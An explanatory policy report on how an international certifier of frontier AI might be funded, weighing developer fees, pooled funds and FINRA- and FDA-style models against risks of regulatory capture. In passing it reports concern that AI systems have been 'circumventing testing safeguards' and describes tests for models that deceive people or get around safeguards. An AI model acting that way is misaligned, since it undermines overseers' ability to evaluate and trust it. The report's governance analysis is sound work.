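# Could developer fees fund an international certifier of frontier AI?

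## What an international AI certifier would do and what it would cost

An international AI certifier would examine the most capable AI systems, or the companies that build them, against set standards and then grant or refuse approval. No organisation with members from many countries does this now. Some governments test AI models through their own institutes, and developers test their own products and sometimes let outsiders test them.

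Governments and AI companies have begun to discuss an international AI certifier. It would need money for specialist staff, computing power and secure premises. The companies it examines could easily afford this, which makes them the obvious source of funds. But whoever pays an examiner may gain some influence over the result.

### What there is to certify

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers that computers adjust step by step until the model performs well on vast amounts of data. This process, called a training run, can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. The developer then tests the model and either releases it or keeps it for its own use. A certifier could intervene at several points along the way.

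The certifier could review a training run before it starts. There would be no model to test yet, so examiners would have to judge the developer's plan: how much computing power it intends to use, what abilities it expects the model to have, how it will guard the model against theft, and what would make it stop the run.

An international certifier could examine an AI model before its release. Examiners would try to get the model to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, try to break its safeguards, and look for signs that it pursues aims its developer did not intend. The closest everyday comparison is the approval of a new medicine.

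The certifier could instead audit the developer's safety practices: who has authority to halt a project, how staff monitor models in use, and how quickly the company reports accidents. This would be closer to auditing an airline's safety than to inspecting one aircraft.

What the certifier reviews, and when, affects its income as well as safety. The fee for a review before training would fall due before the model has earned anything. Reviews before release come in bursts, on the developers' schedule, so a certifier funded by them would have an uneven income. Audits of developers' practices can be scheduled at regular intervals, which would make income steadier. If certification were required only at release, a company that used a powerful model only in-house would never have to submit it.

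The idea predates the current diplomacy. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, sorted the possible jobs of international AI bodies into types. One was monitoring compliance through audits, evaluations, certificates and licences. They gave this job to a hypothetical "Advanced AI Governance Organization", with the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) among its precedents. They were more confident about setting standards than about checking compliance, and listed monitoring only as something the organisation might do. They doubted that standards could keep up with the technology, and did not know what would persuade states to join. They thought monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be "highly difficult", though rival powers might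 still share an interest in safety.

### Who the developers are

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. In the United States, the group includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The best-known Chinese candidates are DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Other countries have capable firms, such as Mistral in France, but few that anyone would call frontier developers. Because the group has no clear boundary, a certifier would have to define it, and that definition would determine which companies pay fees.

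The United States and China dominate frontier models, computing power and applications, according to *Trusted AI Partnerships* (2026), a brief from Clingendael, the Dutch institute of international relations. Cost explains much of this dominance. In *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, Curl (2024) noted that technology giants were planning to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and warned that even countries acting together might be priced out of computing power and talent. The United States has the largest cloud companies and the most private capital. China has similarly ambitious internet companies, many engineers and a state that backs the industry. These have helped its developers keep competing despite American, Japanese and Dutch export controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them.

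So a certifier without these two countries would miss most of the frontier AI it was set up to examine and most of the firms whose fees could fund it.

### Where the proposal stands

The most direct request for an international body came in September 2026, in a joint statement by national leaders titled *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The President of Finland's copy, dated 21 September, lists leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The Dutch government published the statement the next day, when the list had grown to 21 countries and the Commission, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). By 25 September it had reached 26 countries, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

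The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by qualified outsiders with enough access to judge the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models pass agreed capability levels.

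That is some way short of a certifier. "Explore" commits nobody to anything, and an institution that enables verification might only supply methods to national examiners. The text doesn't mention money or a power to refuse approval.

The absentees matter at least as much. On the day of the Dutch publication, Stanciuc counted the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed, although the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement. The list of signatories then grew, but three days later Perspektif still found neither the United States nor China on it. That same month, President Trump instead brought together several top executives, who signed an agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as focused mainly on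 self-regulation.

The Paris Call, a declaration that companies signed alongside governments, followed on 9 November. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, now including Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies. Those companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google, Meta, SpaceX or any Chinese developer. Two weeks later, French President Emmanuel Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

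The declaration's signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also promise compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, with oversight by those authorities and independent third-party evaluation. Any approval would therefore remain national. Developers make a weaker commitment to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, which leaves much to their judgement. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The declaration does go further than the September statement in committing developers to being able to shut models down during training and internal use as well as after release.

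On 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, closed a summit in Barbados by asking member states to begin talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), it would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted states to develop it within a year. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to see it through. The money discussed in Barbados was for AI capacity in the Global South, not for the framework. The summit's closing appeal urged investment in that capacity, and Guterres has proposed a global fund for it.

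The next day Guterres told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account, and that AI needs the same treatment (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The comparison is fair, but it doesn't quite support an international certifier, because national or European authorities issue most of the approvals in all three fields. International bodies mainly write standards and check on states. An international body that itself passed or failed private companies' products would be doing something the UN system rarely does.

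The certifier would also need someone to enforce its decisions. Developers would have little reason to pay for approval if it were voluntary, so the fee income depends on national laws that require approval or on a rule that makes it a condition of market access. Macron has argued for something close to a market access rule, with acceptance of the Paris principles as the condition of entry.

### Where an international body gets its money

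Curl divides the income of international organisations into three types.

Assessed contributions are payments that member governments owe under an agreed formula, based on a measure such as national income or, as at the World Trade Organization, a country's share of trade. They are the steadiest source of funding and the hardest to get governments to accept, because they recur every year and no single member controls them.

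Voluntary contributions are gifts from governments, companies or foundations. Donors like them because they can attach conditions or stop giving. The World Health Organization gets more than three quarters of its budget this way. Curl reports that some observers suspect it was slow to declare the coronavirus an emergency because it feared losing Chinese money, though this is hard to prove. A body whose verdicts are bound to anger someone should be able to do its core work without any voluntary contributions, and Curl makes this one of five principles for funding an AI organisation.

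The third source is the body's own earnings from selling publications or charging for services, which usually supplement its other income. In 2024 the International Telecommunication Union drew 20.9% of its budget from such activities, including fees for radio filings. The International Organization for Standardization got nearly a third of its 2023 revenue from royalties on the sale of standards.

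Fees provide most of the income of at least one international body, the World Intellectual Property Organization. Inventors and companies use this UN agency to seek patents and trademarks in many countries at once. Its fees come from very many applicants, so fees can fund an international body, at least where no single payer matters much.

A certifier's fees could take several forms, and the differences are easy to miss:

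- An **approval fee** is due only if the certifier approves.
- A **submission fee** is due when a developer hands in a model for review, whatever the verdict.
- An **annual levy** is a yearly charge, set by formula, that a firm owes whether or not it submits anything.

Suppose developers submit ten models in a year and the certifier refuses three. With an approval fee of $1 million, it earns $7 million, and each refusal costs it $1 million. With a submission fee of the same size, it earns $10 million whatever it decides, but it loses $1 million each time a developer chooses not to submit. A levy that raises $10 million brings in the same amount whether models are refused or never submitted. But it requires somebody with the power to collect it and a decision about the fee base, meaning which firms pay and what the charge is based on, such as revenue, computing power or the number of models.

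### How much it would need

Curl's article uses the annual budgets of 20 existing international organisations, grouped by function, to estimate roughly what an AI body with each function might cost. The budgets ranged from $10 million for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to $3 billion for the International Space Station.

| Function of the AI body | Curl's estimate, per year |
|---|---|
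| Building scientific consensus | $5–50 million |
| Political coordination | $50–500 million |
| Enforcing standards | $50–500 million |
| Managing systemic risk and crises | $100 million–1 billion |
| Joint research | $1–10 billion |
| Sharing benefits | $1–10 billion |

A certifier belongs in the third row, where the IAEA is the most cited model. The estimate is an analogy with existing budgets, and nobody counted the examiners or priced the computing time. The top of the range is ten times the bottom, so it gives only the order of magnitude. Curl calls the existing budgets imperfect proxies, and thinks political feasibility is probably a bigger obstacle to this kind of body than funding. The range is still useful for a first look at whether fees could cover the cost.

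On the same article's figures, developer fees could not fund the certifier. Curl supposes that member states legally require all leading AI companies to submit to audits, and that about 45 companies pay about $200,000 each. That would raise $9 million, which the article rounds to $10 million. Fees would then cover between 18% and a little under 2% of a $50–500 million budget. They would also raise less than the $10 million that Curl gives as the annual budget of the US government's AI safety institute at the time. That institute concentrated on evaluating models, while the British institute had a wider remit and about $132 million.

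Both numbers in that multiplication date from October 2024, and neither suits the certifier now under discussion. The 45 were companies with the resources to build their own foundation models (large general-purpose models), a much wider group than the frontier developers. The price came from a US Chamber of Commerce estimate that an AI audit can cost a company hundreds of thousands of dollars. The September signatories want experts with enough access to assess the risks to evaluate systems that, in their words, have been "circumventing testing safeguards". That sounds like much more work than the audit in the Chamber's estimate.

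It is hard to say how much more, because no international certifier exists in 2026 and the price has to be estimated from assumptions about the work. If ten evaluators spent three months on one model, at $400,000 per person per year including overheads, labour alone would cost $1 million, five times the 2024 figure. If ten developers each submitted three models a year, the labour would cost $30 million, before adding computing, reviews of training runs, audits of safety practice or the writing of standards. These inputs are invented for illustration, and a shorter review or heavy use of automated testing would lower the total. But only fairly optimistic assumptions would bring it back to $200,000 per developer per year.

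Developers could still afford the certifier. To raise the whole $50–500 million a year from 45 firms, it would have to charge each $1.1–11 million. With ten firms, the charge would be $5–50 million each. Curl notes that listed companies spend an average of $2.2 million on complying with the financial reporting rules of America's Sarbanes-Oxley Act. If 45 AI companies paid that much, the certifier would collect $99 million, about twice the low end of the range. Companies that plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres could easily pay even the highest of these charges.

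## The case for making developers pay

The case for charging developers starts with fairness, since frontier developers create the risks that a certifier would look for and keep the profits when a model sells. If governments paid for the examinations, taxpayers in countries with no AI industry would cover a business cost of some of the world's richest companies. Environmental law in many countries applies the same principle by making polluters pay for the clean-up.

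Industry has funded its own safety inspections before. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed one person. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how more than 20 entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the first TÜV, one of the German inspection bodies that now check cars and medical devices. The precedent is imperfect because the association also insured the boilers, so a careless inspection could cost it money. A certifier funded only by fees would lack that financial incentive to be accurate.

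Developers can also afford to fund a certifier, even if only ten of them share the bill. Governments could too, but they are unreliable payers. The United States stopped paying its dues to UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, in 2011 after the organisation admitted Palestine, and it left the World Health Organization in January 2026. Governments would have an obvious motive to withdraw from a certifier, or stop paying it, if its verdicts could hurt their leading companies.

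National testing bodies also have political problems. The director of the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, resigned in July 2026 after about three months. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn 2026) reports that the administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because that person had worked at Anthropic. A body outside government could hire people who have worked at AI developers, and if fees funded it, it could offer them salaries closer to those at developers.

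A certifier funded by fees would still depend partly on governments, because a hostile government could drop the rule that makes developers seek approval. But repealing a law usually takes longer and attracts more attention than missing a payment. Fees also make the certifier easier to set up, since no finance ministry has to provide the money. Kahn expects the White House to see that as an advantage.

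### Hassabis's proposal

Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, set out the best-known version of this position in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay of 14 July 2026. He wants the United States to set up a standards body for frontier AI, which could be a public-private partnership under federal oversight or a self-regulatory organisation. A self-regulatory organisation is a private body that makes and enforces rules for the industry that funds it, usually under a public regulator.

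Hassabis devotes one sentence of the essay to funding, which he writes "would need to be substantial and likely mostly come from industry" so that the body could attract first-rate technical staff and pay for large-scale testing. He gives no amount or formula, and doesn't say whether developers would pay per model or per year, or who would supply the rest of the money. Those details largely determine whether payers gain influence over the body.

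The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis went further in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* and described a board with an independent majority. Winners of the Turing Award, computing's top prize, would serve with people from industry, government and open source.

The body would decide which models to examine by setting thresholds on a group of benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and raising those thresholds as the technology improves. Developers would share models that scored above the thresholds up to 30 days before release. Examiners would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories would take part when national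 security was at stake. At first the body would consult developers when writing its tests. Later it would build its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

The scheme would start as voluntary. Once the tests had proved effective and robust, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the US market. Hassabis thinks that step "could quickly follow", but sets no date and doesn't say who would judge whether the tests work. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI and scientific director of the safety nonprofit LawZero, accepts the pragmatic case for starting this way. But Kahn reports that Bengio wants a precise roadmap to the mandatory stage, and independent audits of whether companies meet the standards. The timing also affects funding, because while the scheme is voluntary, a developer that dislikes a verdict can stop submitting models, and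 presumably stop paying.

The proposed tests could also apply to frontier models from any country, and Hassabis hopes the American body would be a starting point for shared international standards. If approval became compulsory, a Chinese or French developer would need it to sell to American customers. Kahn compares this to medicines, where many national regulators rely heavily on decisions by the US Food and Drug Administration. An American body might therefore come to act as an international certifier without a treaty, and it could charge foreign firms that want to enter the American market. But a single government would oversee it, and, as Kahn points out, it would have no power over a model that another country built for its own military.

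Industry leaders liked the idea. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both called it thoughtful, and Musk added that it was a good starting point for discussions. Kahn also lists as supporters Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, and the heads of the technology companies Block and Box. Even David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has generally opposed technology regulation, thought it better than direct government regulation. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the framework "excellent", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Such agreement among rivals is unusual, but praising the framework does not commit them to funding it.

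Clark's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from its first day to block a model's release. Altman separately proposes a US-led international forum, modelled on the IAEA, that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply. His plan is closer to an international certifier than either of the others.

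### How FINRA works

Hassabis took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as a model. FINRA is a private non-profit body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms, watches the markets for manipulation, licenses brokers and settles disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets, oversees FINRA, reviews its rules, including those on fees, and hears appeals against its disciplinary decisions.

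FINRA's income is secure because US law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to join, and a firm can't stop paying and stay in business. A little over 3,000 firms each pay a yearly assessment on gross revenue and a charge for every broker they register. FINRA also collects a small fee on securities sales and charges separately for services such as registrations and document reviews. Most of the money is therefore due whatever FINRA concludes about a firm, so it is much closer to an annual levy than to an approval fee.

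FINRA's rules also limit the payers' influence. Its board must have more governors from outside the industry than from inside it. Member firms elect some of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, medium and large firms. FINRA also keeps fines separate from its operating funds, so it can't balance its budget by punishing more firms. The board must approve any spending of fine money, which can go only to limited purposes such as capital projects and investor education.

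An AI body could copy FINRA's revenue-based levy, outside majority and treatment of fines, but it might have only ten payers instead of 3,000, so losing any one of them would noticeably reduce its income. FINRA also mostly supervises how firms behave, while Hassabis's body would eventually pass or fail single products in which a developer might have invested billions of dollars. Kahn notes that no federal agency except the SEC has a clear legal basis for handing powers to a self-regulatory organisation, so a version under any other agency would probably need a new law.

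FINRA's record is disputed. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, a former FINRA head of enforcement, has said its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. FINRA can also label high-risk brokerages "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year it had this power. SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label.

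The complaints Kahn collects should worry anyone who wants to copy the model, but they don't establish that the funding is to blame. SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes, so it is not neutral, and people accuse tax-funded regulators of leniency too. Credit ratings offer a better test of whether an assessor's judgment depends on who pays.

### From a White House draft to a private authority

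The Trump administration was considering a similar body when Hassabis published the essay. In June its export controls had led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI had then changed the release of one of its own models at the government's request. Both companies called the interventions excessive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped draw up a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. By 20 July the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Nobody had yet decided how to fund the regulator.

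Officials then circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation covering companies that make state-of-the-art models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Progress had reportedly stopped by 28 August (Hess, 2026, *US still pinning down AI approach as plans for self-regulating body*).

Accounts of the reason differ, especially on the role of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reported that Zuckerberg had advised President Trump against the idea. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) gives a milder version, in which Trump called Zuckerberg in the week of 17 August and Zuckerberg asked for appointees who shared the president's light-touch approach, but did not ask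 him to scrap the plan. In both versions, Meta, one of the body's largest potential payers, was lobbying the president about it before it existed.

Musk may have changed sides as well. Duprey (2026), in *Gang of 3*, an article on an investment site, says Musk, Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called Trump in September to oppose AI regulation. If so, Musk's praise in July was a poor guide to what SpaceX would support, let alone pay for. But the calls can't explain the stall, because the draft had already run into trouble in August.

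According to *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026), the White House was weighing two options for an AI regulator by early September, both of which the industry would run. One was a FINRA-style body funded by the firms it would oversee. The other was a voluntary ratings scheme like the Motion Picture Association's for films.

Without waiting for a decision, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began discussing a standards body of their own. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that these talks were under way before 12 September, when Amodei publicly urged AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three planned to go ahead without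 government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027.

李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* gives the fullest account of the plan in Chinese. The Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, turn the developers' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, and set qualifications for auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should also test models itself. CAISI already does some of this testing, but some members doubt that it has the resources. The people under discussion for senior posts included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, though the group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

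Nobody has disclosed how the Authority would be funded. The reports from late September contain no budget, fee scale or division of costs among the founders. Industry money is only a fair guess, based on the founders and the model. The membership rules were also unsettled, and Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, found no description of the Authority's enforcement powers.

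By September, the plan lacked much of what it had included in July. FINRA can take its members' money and still claim some independence because the SEC oversees it and the law stops firms from leaving. The September reports describe an Authority with no public regulator above it, and they don't suggest that the law would require developers to join. A founding company unhappy with its verdicts could presumably leave and withdraw its contribution. Bringing the government back in later might solve this. According to 李, the White House had told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it intervened further, which leaves that possibility open.

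### A pooled fund

A year before Hassabis's essay, Koivula of the Future of Life Institute and Tlaie of SaferAI, both organisations concerned with AI risk, proposed a specific formula. Frontier developers would pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common AI Assessment Fund, and philanthropists could also contribute. An independent non-profit would manage the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.

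The leading companies' capital spending at the time ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would owe about $10–50 million. Koivula and Tlaie compare this with what large American listed companies pay their financial auditors. Ten contributors of this size would raise $100–500 million, which covers most of the budget range that Curl's comparison with existing organisations suggests for a certifier.

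The fund would also grow with the industry. A company that doubled its spending from $100 billion to $200 billion would owe $100 million instead of $50 million, with no need to negotiate the increase. Assessed contributions from governments rarely rise so easily. But the fund would shrink if developers spent less. Hassabis wants a standards body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among developers, and a body funded by a share of their spending would reduce its own income by doing so.

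Basing the fee on capital spending also creates a problem. Data centre owners do most of that spending, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from other companies. Read literally, the formula could charge a data centre's owner far more than the developer whose model needs examining. Counting rented computing power as well as owned would fix much of this.

More importantly, the fund, not the company, would select and pay the assessors. Many organisations that evaluate AI models are small, and one may depend on a single developer's contracts to survive. Such an assessor has reason to worry that a harsh report will lose it the developer's business. Koivula and Tlaie cite the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from it in consulting fees and overlooked signs of fraud. If the fund assigns the work, a developer can't reward a lenient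 assessor with another contract or punish a strict one by hiring a competitor.

Assessors can still have financial reasons to favor a company. Some will have come from AI companies and may hold shares they can't yet sell. Others may hope for a job at a company they are examining. Koivula and Tlaie therefore want eligibility rules for assessors, rotation after a set period with one company, a protected channel for reporting interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. Even with these rules, pooling fees moves some of the pressure from the assessors to whoever manages the fund.

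Koivula and Tlaie suggest starting with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. It already has a shared fund with an independent administrator, so developers can pool money and let someone else distribute it. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page describes the fund as an initiative of more than $10 million, paid for by the founders and several philanthropists. That total is about what one smaller contributor would be asked to give under the plan, and the fund pays for research, not for assessments of its donors' products. Koivula and Tlaie look to insurers and liability law to strengthen the incentives later, with lower premiums for companies that undergo credible assessment. Until then, the contributions would be voluntary.

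### Small and open-weight developers

A certifier that the biggest developers found and fund could put other developers at a disadvantage. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complicated approval process. Start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder, as Axios notes, and rules meant to make AI safer could protect the largest companies. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying that the dispute is over who writes the rules and whose interests they protect.

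Hassabis's answer is to exempt models below the frontier thresholds, including those of start-ups and universities, from the process altogether. That covers most small developers, but the thresholds measure a model's ability, not its developer's wealth. A small company that built an unusually good model cheaply would lose its exemption just as it began to compete. In July the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Claims Journal describes as a rival to more expensive systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. Exempting such a model because its maker is small would defeat the purpose of certification, since a low development cost doesn't make a dangerous ability any safer.

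It makes more sense to examine the model and scale the fee to the developer's spending. If a review costs $1 million, a flat submission fee to cover it would equal 0.001% of spending for a company that invests $100 billion, but 5% for a start-up that invests $20 million. Under Koivula and Tlaie's 0.05% formula, the start-up would owe $10,000.

The charge could also be zero. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) reports a suggestion from experts whom the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative convened to discuss a planned British law on frontier AI. They suggested that the government offer free evaluations and safety certification to open-weight developers, who publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Harm from an openly shared model is hard to trace back to the company that released it, so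 ordinary regulation is less effective on these developers. A free service would give them a reason to take part.

Those experts had a government offer in mind. A certifier funded by fees would have to pass the cost of free reviews on to the developers that pay, but the cost would be manageable. At $1 million a review, ten free reviews a year would add $1 million to the annual bill of each of ten large developers. Eligibility should depend on a developer's resources, not on whether its model is open. Alibaba, for example, releases open-weight models but doesn't need a subsidy from its competitors.

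Free reviews would spare a small developer the fee, but probably not the larger costs. It would still need staff to answer the examiners' questions, might have to delay a release for a month, and would have to fix whatever the examiners found. Free reviews also wouldn't address Gomez's complaint about who writes the rules. 李 reports that the Authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, and that Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round but could come under its standards later. Giving those developers seats on the board, as Hassabis proposed in July, would address that complaint better than a discount.

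## The case for keeping developers' money out

Board seats would give smaller developers a say in the rules, but the certifier would still depend on money from the companies it judges. Some critics think no choice of board members can fix that, and want other sources to fund at least part of the work.

Critics worry that developer fees could make a certifier lenient over some years, even if nobody takes a bribe or decides to lower its standards. Suppose ten developers each pay a tenth of the certifier's budget. It refuses to certify a model from one of them, and that company responds by lobbying for a cheaper rival body. The certifier's managers now know that a refusal can put a tenth of their budget at risk, and they may remember this when they choose the next test or decide who should lead the next review. Examiners who get on well with developers will probably be promoted, while those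 who don't will leave.

AI testing leaves a lot of room for that kind of drift because examiners have few settled measurements. In a podcast by Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, *How to Design a Better AI Regulator* (2026), Elham Tabassi, a former chief AI adviser at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compared the task to building a ruler while using it. If a model gave useful help with a dangerous biology task in three attempts out of 100, an examiner could reasonably call that a failure or decide that the help was too trivial to matter. If one judgment threatens the budget and the other protects it, examiners may start to favor the second in close calls.

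Industry funding could also make governments distrust sound approvals. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, predict that allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will hesitate to accept an American, industry-funded body as a judge of international standards. An international certifier would need governments like these to enforce its decisions. The prediction is the judgement of three experts, not the result of a survey of governments, and it combines two objections, that the body is American and that industry funds it. Funding the body through taxes would address only the second. A certifier with many member countries would avoid the first but still face the second if it took developers' money.

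### Lessons from drugs and finance

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) looks at how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gets its funding. AI Now, which studies the power of technology companies, takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency, but it concludes that a regulator's funding model matters a great deal and can leave the regulator beholden to industry.

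Company fees pay for 65% of the FDA's work, according to one 2022 estimate. AI Now accepts that this gives the agency enough resources for its reviews, but objects that it also makes the agency accountable to the companies whose products it reviews. The FDA negotiates the fees with industry for five years at a time, then reports back regularly on how it spent them and whether it met its deadlines. It also meets industry far more often than it meets the public. AI Now thinks this arrangement weakens the agency and gives the companies potential leverage over it.

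This worry about accountability is plausible, but AI Now doesn't identify a drug that the FDA approved because of the problem. The objection also applies mainly to the bargaining and the reporting, so it has less force against a levy that a legislature sets by formula and that doesn't require reporting to the payers.

AI Now also describes routes to capture that don't depend on fees, so funding a regulator entirely from taxes would not close them. Companies can afford more lobbyists than consumer groups can, and consultants often work for the regulator and the industry at once. Officials may also hope for industry jobs. Scott Gottlieb, for example, joined the board of the drug company Pfizer within four months of announcing his resignation as head of the FDA.

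AI examiners will probably need cloud computing to run their tests, and the main American providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, sell AI products of their own. A certifier that refused all money from developers might still have to pay some of them, and would depend on them for computing capacity.

Graham Steele, a senior fellow at the progressive think tank the Roosevelt Institute, draws on financial regulation instead. In *Financial Crises Teach Us*, Steele (2026) argues that self-regulatory organisations could be part of AI regulation but never the whole of it. He warns against locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. The Roosevelt Institute's *The Art of Evading Regulation* (2026) quotes his view that self-regulation "can be a small part of a broader regulatory framework". He builds on *Fear Itself* by the institute's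 president, Wilkins (2026), which calls for public power and democratic oversight, with workers and civil society taking part.

The history of American finance partly supports Steele, even in the libertarian Cato Institute's account. In the 1930s, Congress left much of the policing of the securities industry to the industry. Gaps emerged, and in 1975 Congress gave the public regulator more power over the private bodies' rules and discipline. As recently as March 2026, an investor advocate at a House hearing called FINRA's rewriting of its rulebook a "path towards securities industry appeasement", according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA's Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing* (2026).

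Steele's point is more about authority than money, though. A strong public regulator could supervise a certifier funded by industry fees. His argument therefore supports a ban on those fees only if supervision can't correct the bias they create.

### Three jobs, three budgets

Vinh Nguyen and his co-authors offer the most detailed plan for limiting industry money. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published their article on 23 July 2026, nine days after Hassabis's essay. Nguyen is a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and his co-author Kat Duffy directs the think tank's AI programme. Nguyen and his co-authors think a FINRA-style body could be a reasonable answer, but they don't want one organisation with one budget to do everything.

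| Job | Who would do it | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications: defining "safe" and "tested" | A process free of developers' influence | Neutral, non-industry sources only |
| Infrastructure: shared testing tools | An engineering body such as MLCommons | AI companies |
| Evaluation: testing the models | Public-interest institutions | Not stated outright |

The ban on company money is strictest for specifications. Nguyen and colleagues write that "no dollar generated by an AI company should influence the process". A company that could influence a specification would not need to influence the examiners. Suppose a specification calls a model dangerous if it helps a novice through half the steps of a harmful procedure. If the threshold is raised to three quarters, some models that used to fail will pass, even though the examiners work as honestly as before.

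They doubt that a board alone can protect this process. FINRA's outside governors outnumber those from industry, but Nguyen and colleagues report concern about "composition drift", in which the outsiders acquire conflicts of interest. In the Klonick and colleagues podcast, Duffy gave the example of a public representative from a state that relies on an industry, who may want much the same things as the industry. She would also stop evaluators from writing the specifications they apply.

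One reason to let companies pay for anything is that they employ most of the people who know how to test these models. Nguyen complained in the podcast that developers hire the competent auditors and then ask why there are no credible outside ones. Under the plan, companies would lend engineers to build the tools, while scholarships and stable careers would gradually produce evaluators who didn't see the job as a step towards working for a developer.

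Shared tools also seem safer for companies to pay for. If every evaluator uses the same software, results can be compared, and one company can less easily arrange special treatment without its rivals noticing.

A broader ban on industry money would also require the certifier to raise more elsewhere. Suppose it needs $100 million a year: $10 million for specifications, $50 million for tools and computing, and $40 million for evaluation. These numbers are invented, but the proportions are plausible because computing costs more than committees. The certifier would have to find all $100 million elsewhere under a total ban, but only $10 million if the ban covered just specifications.

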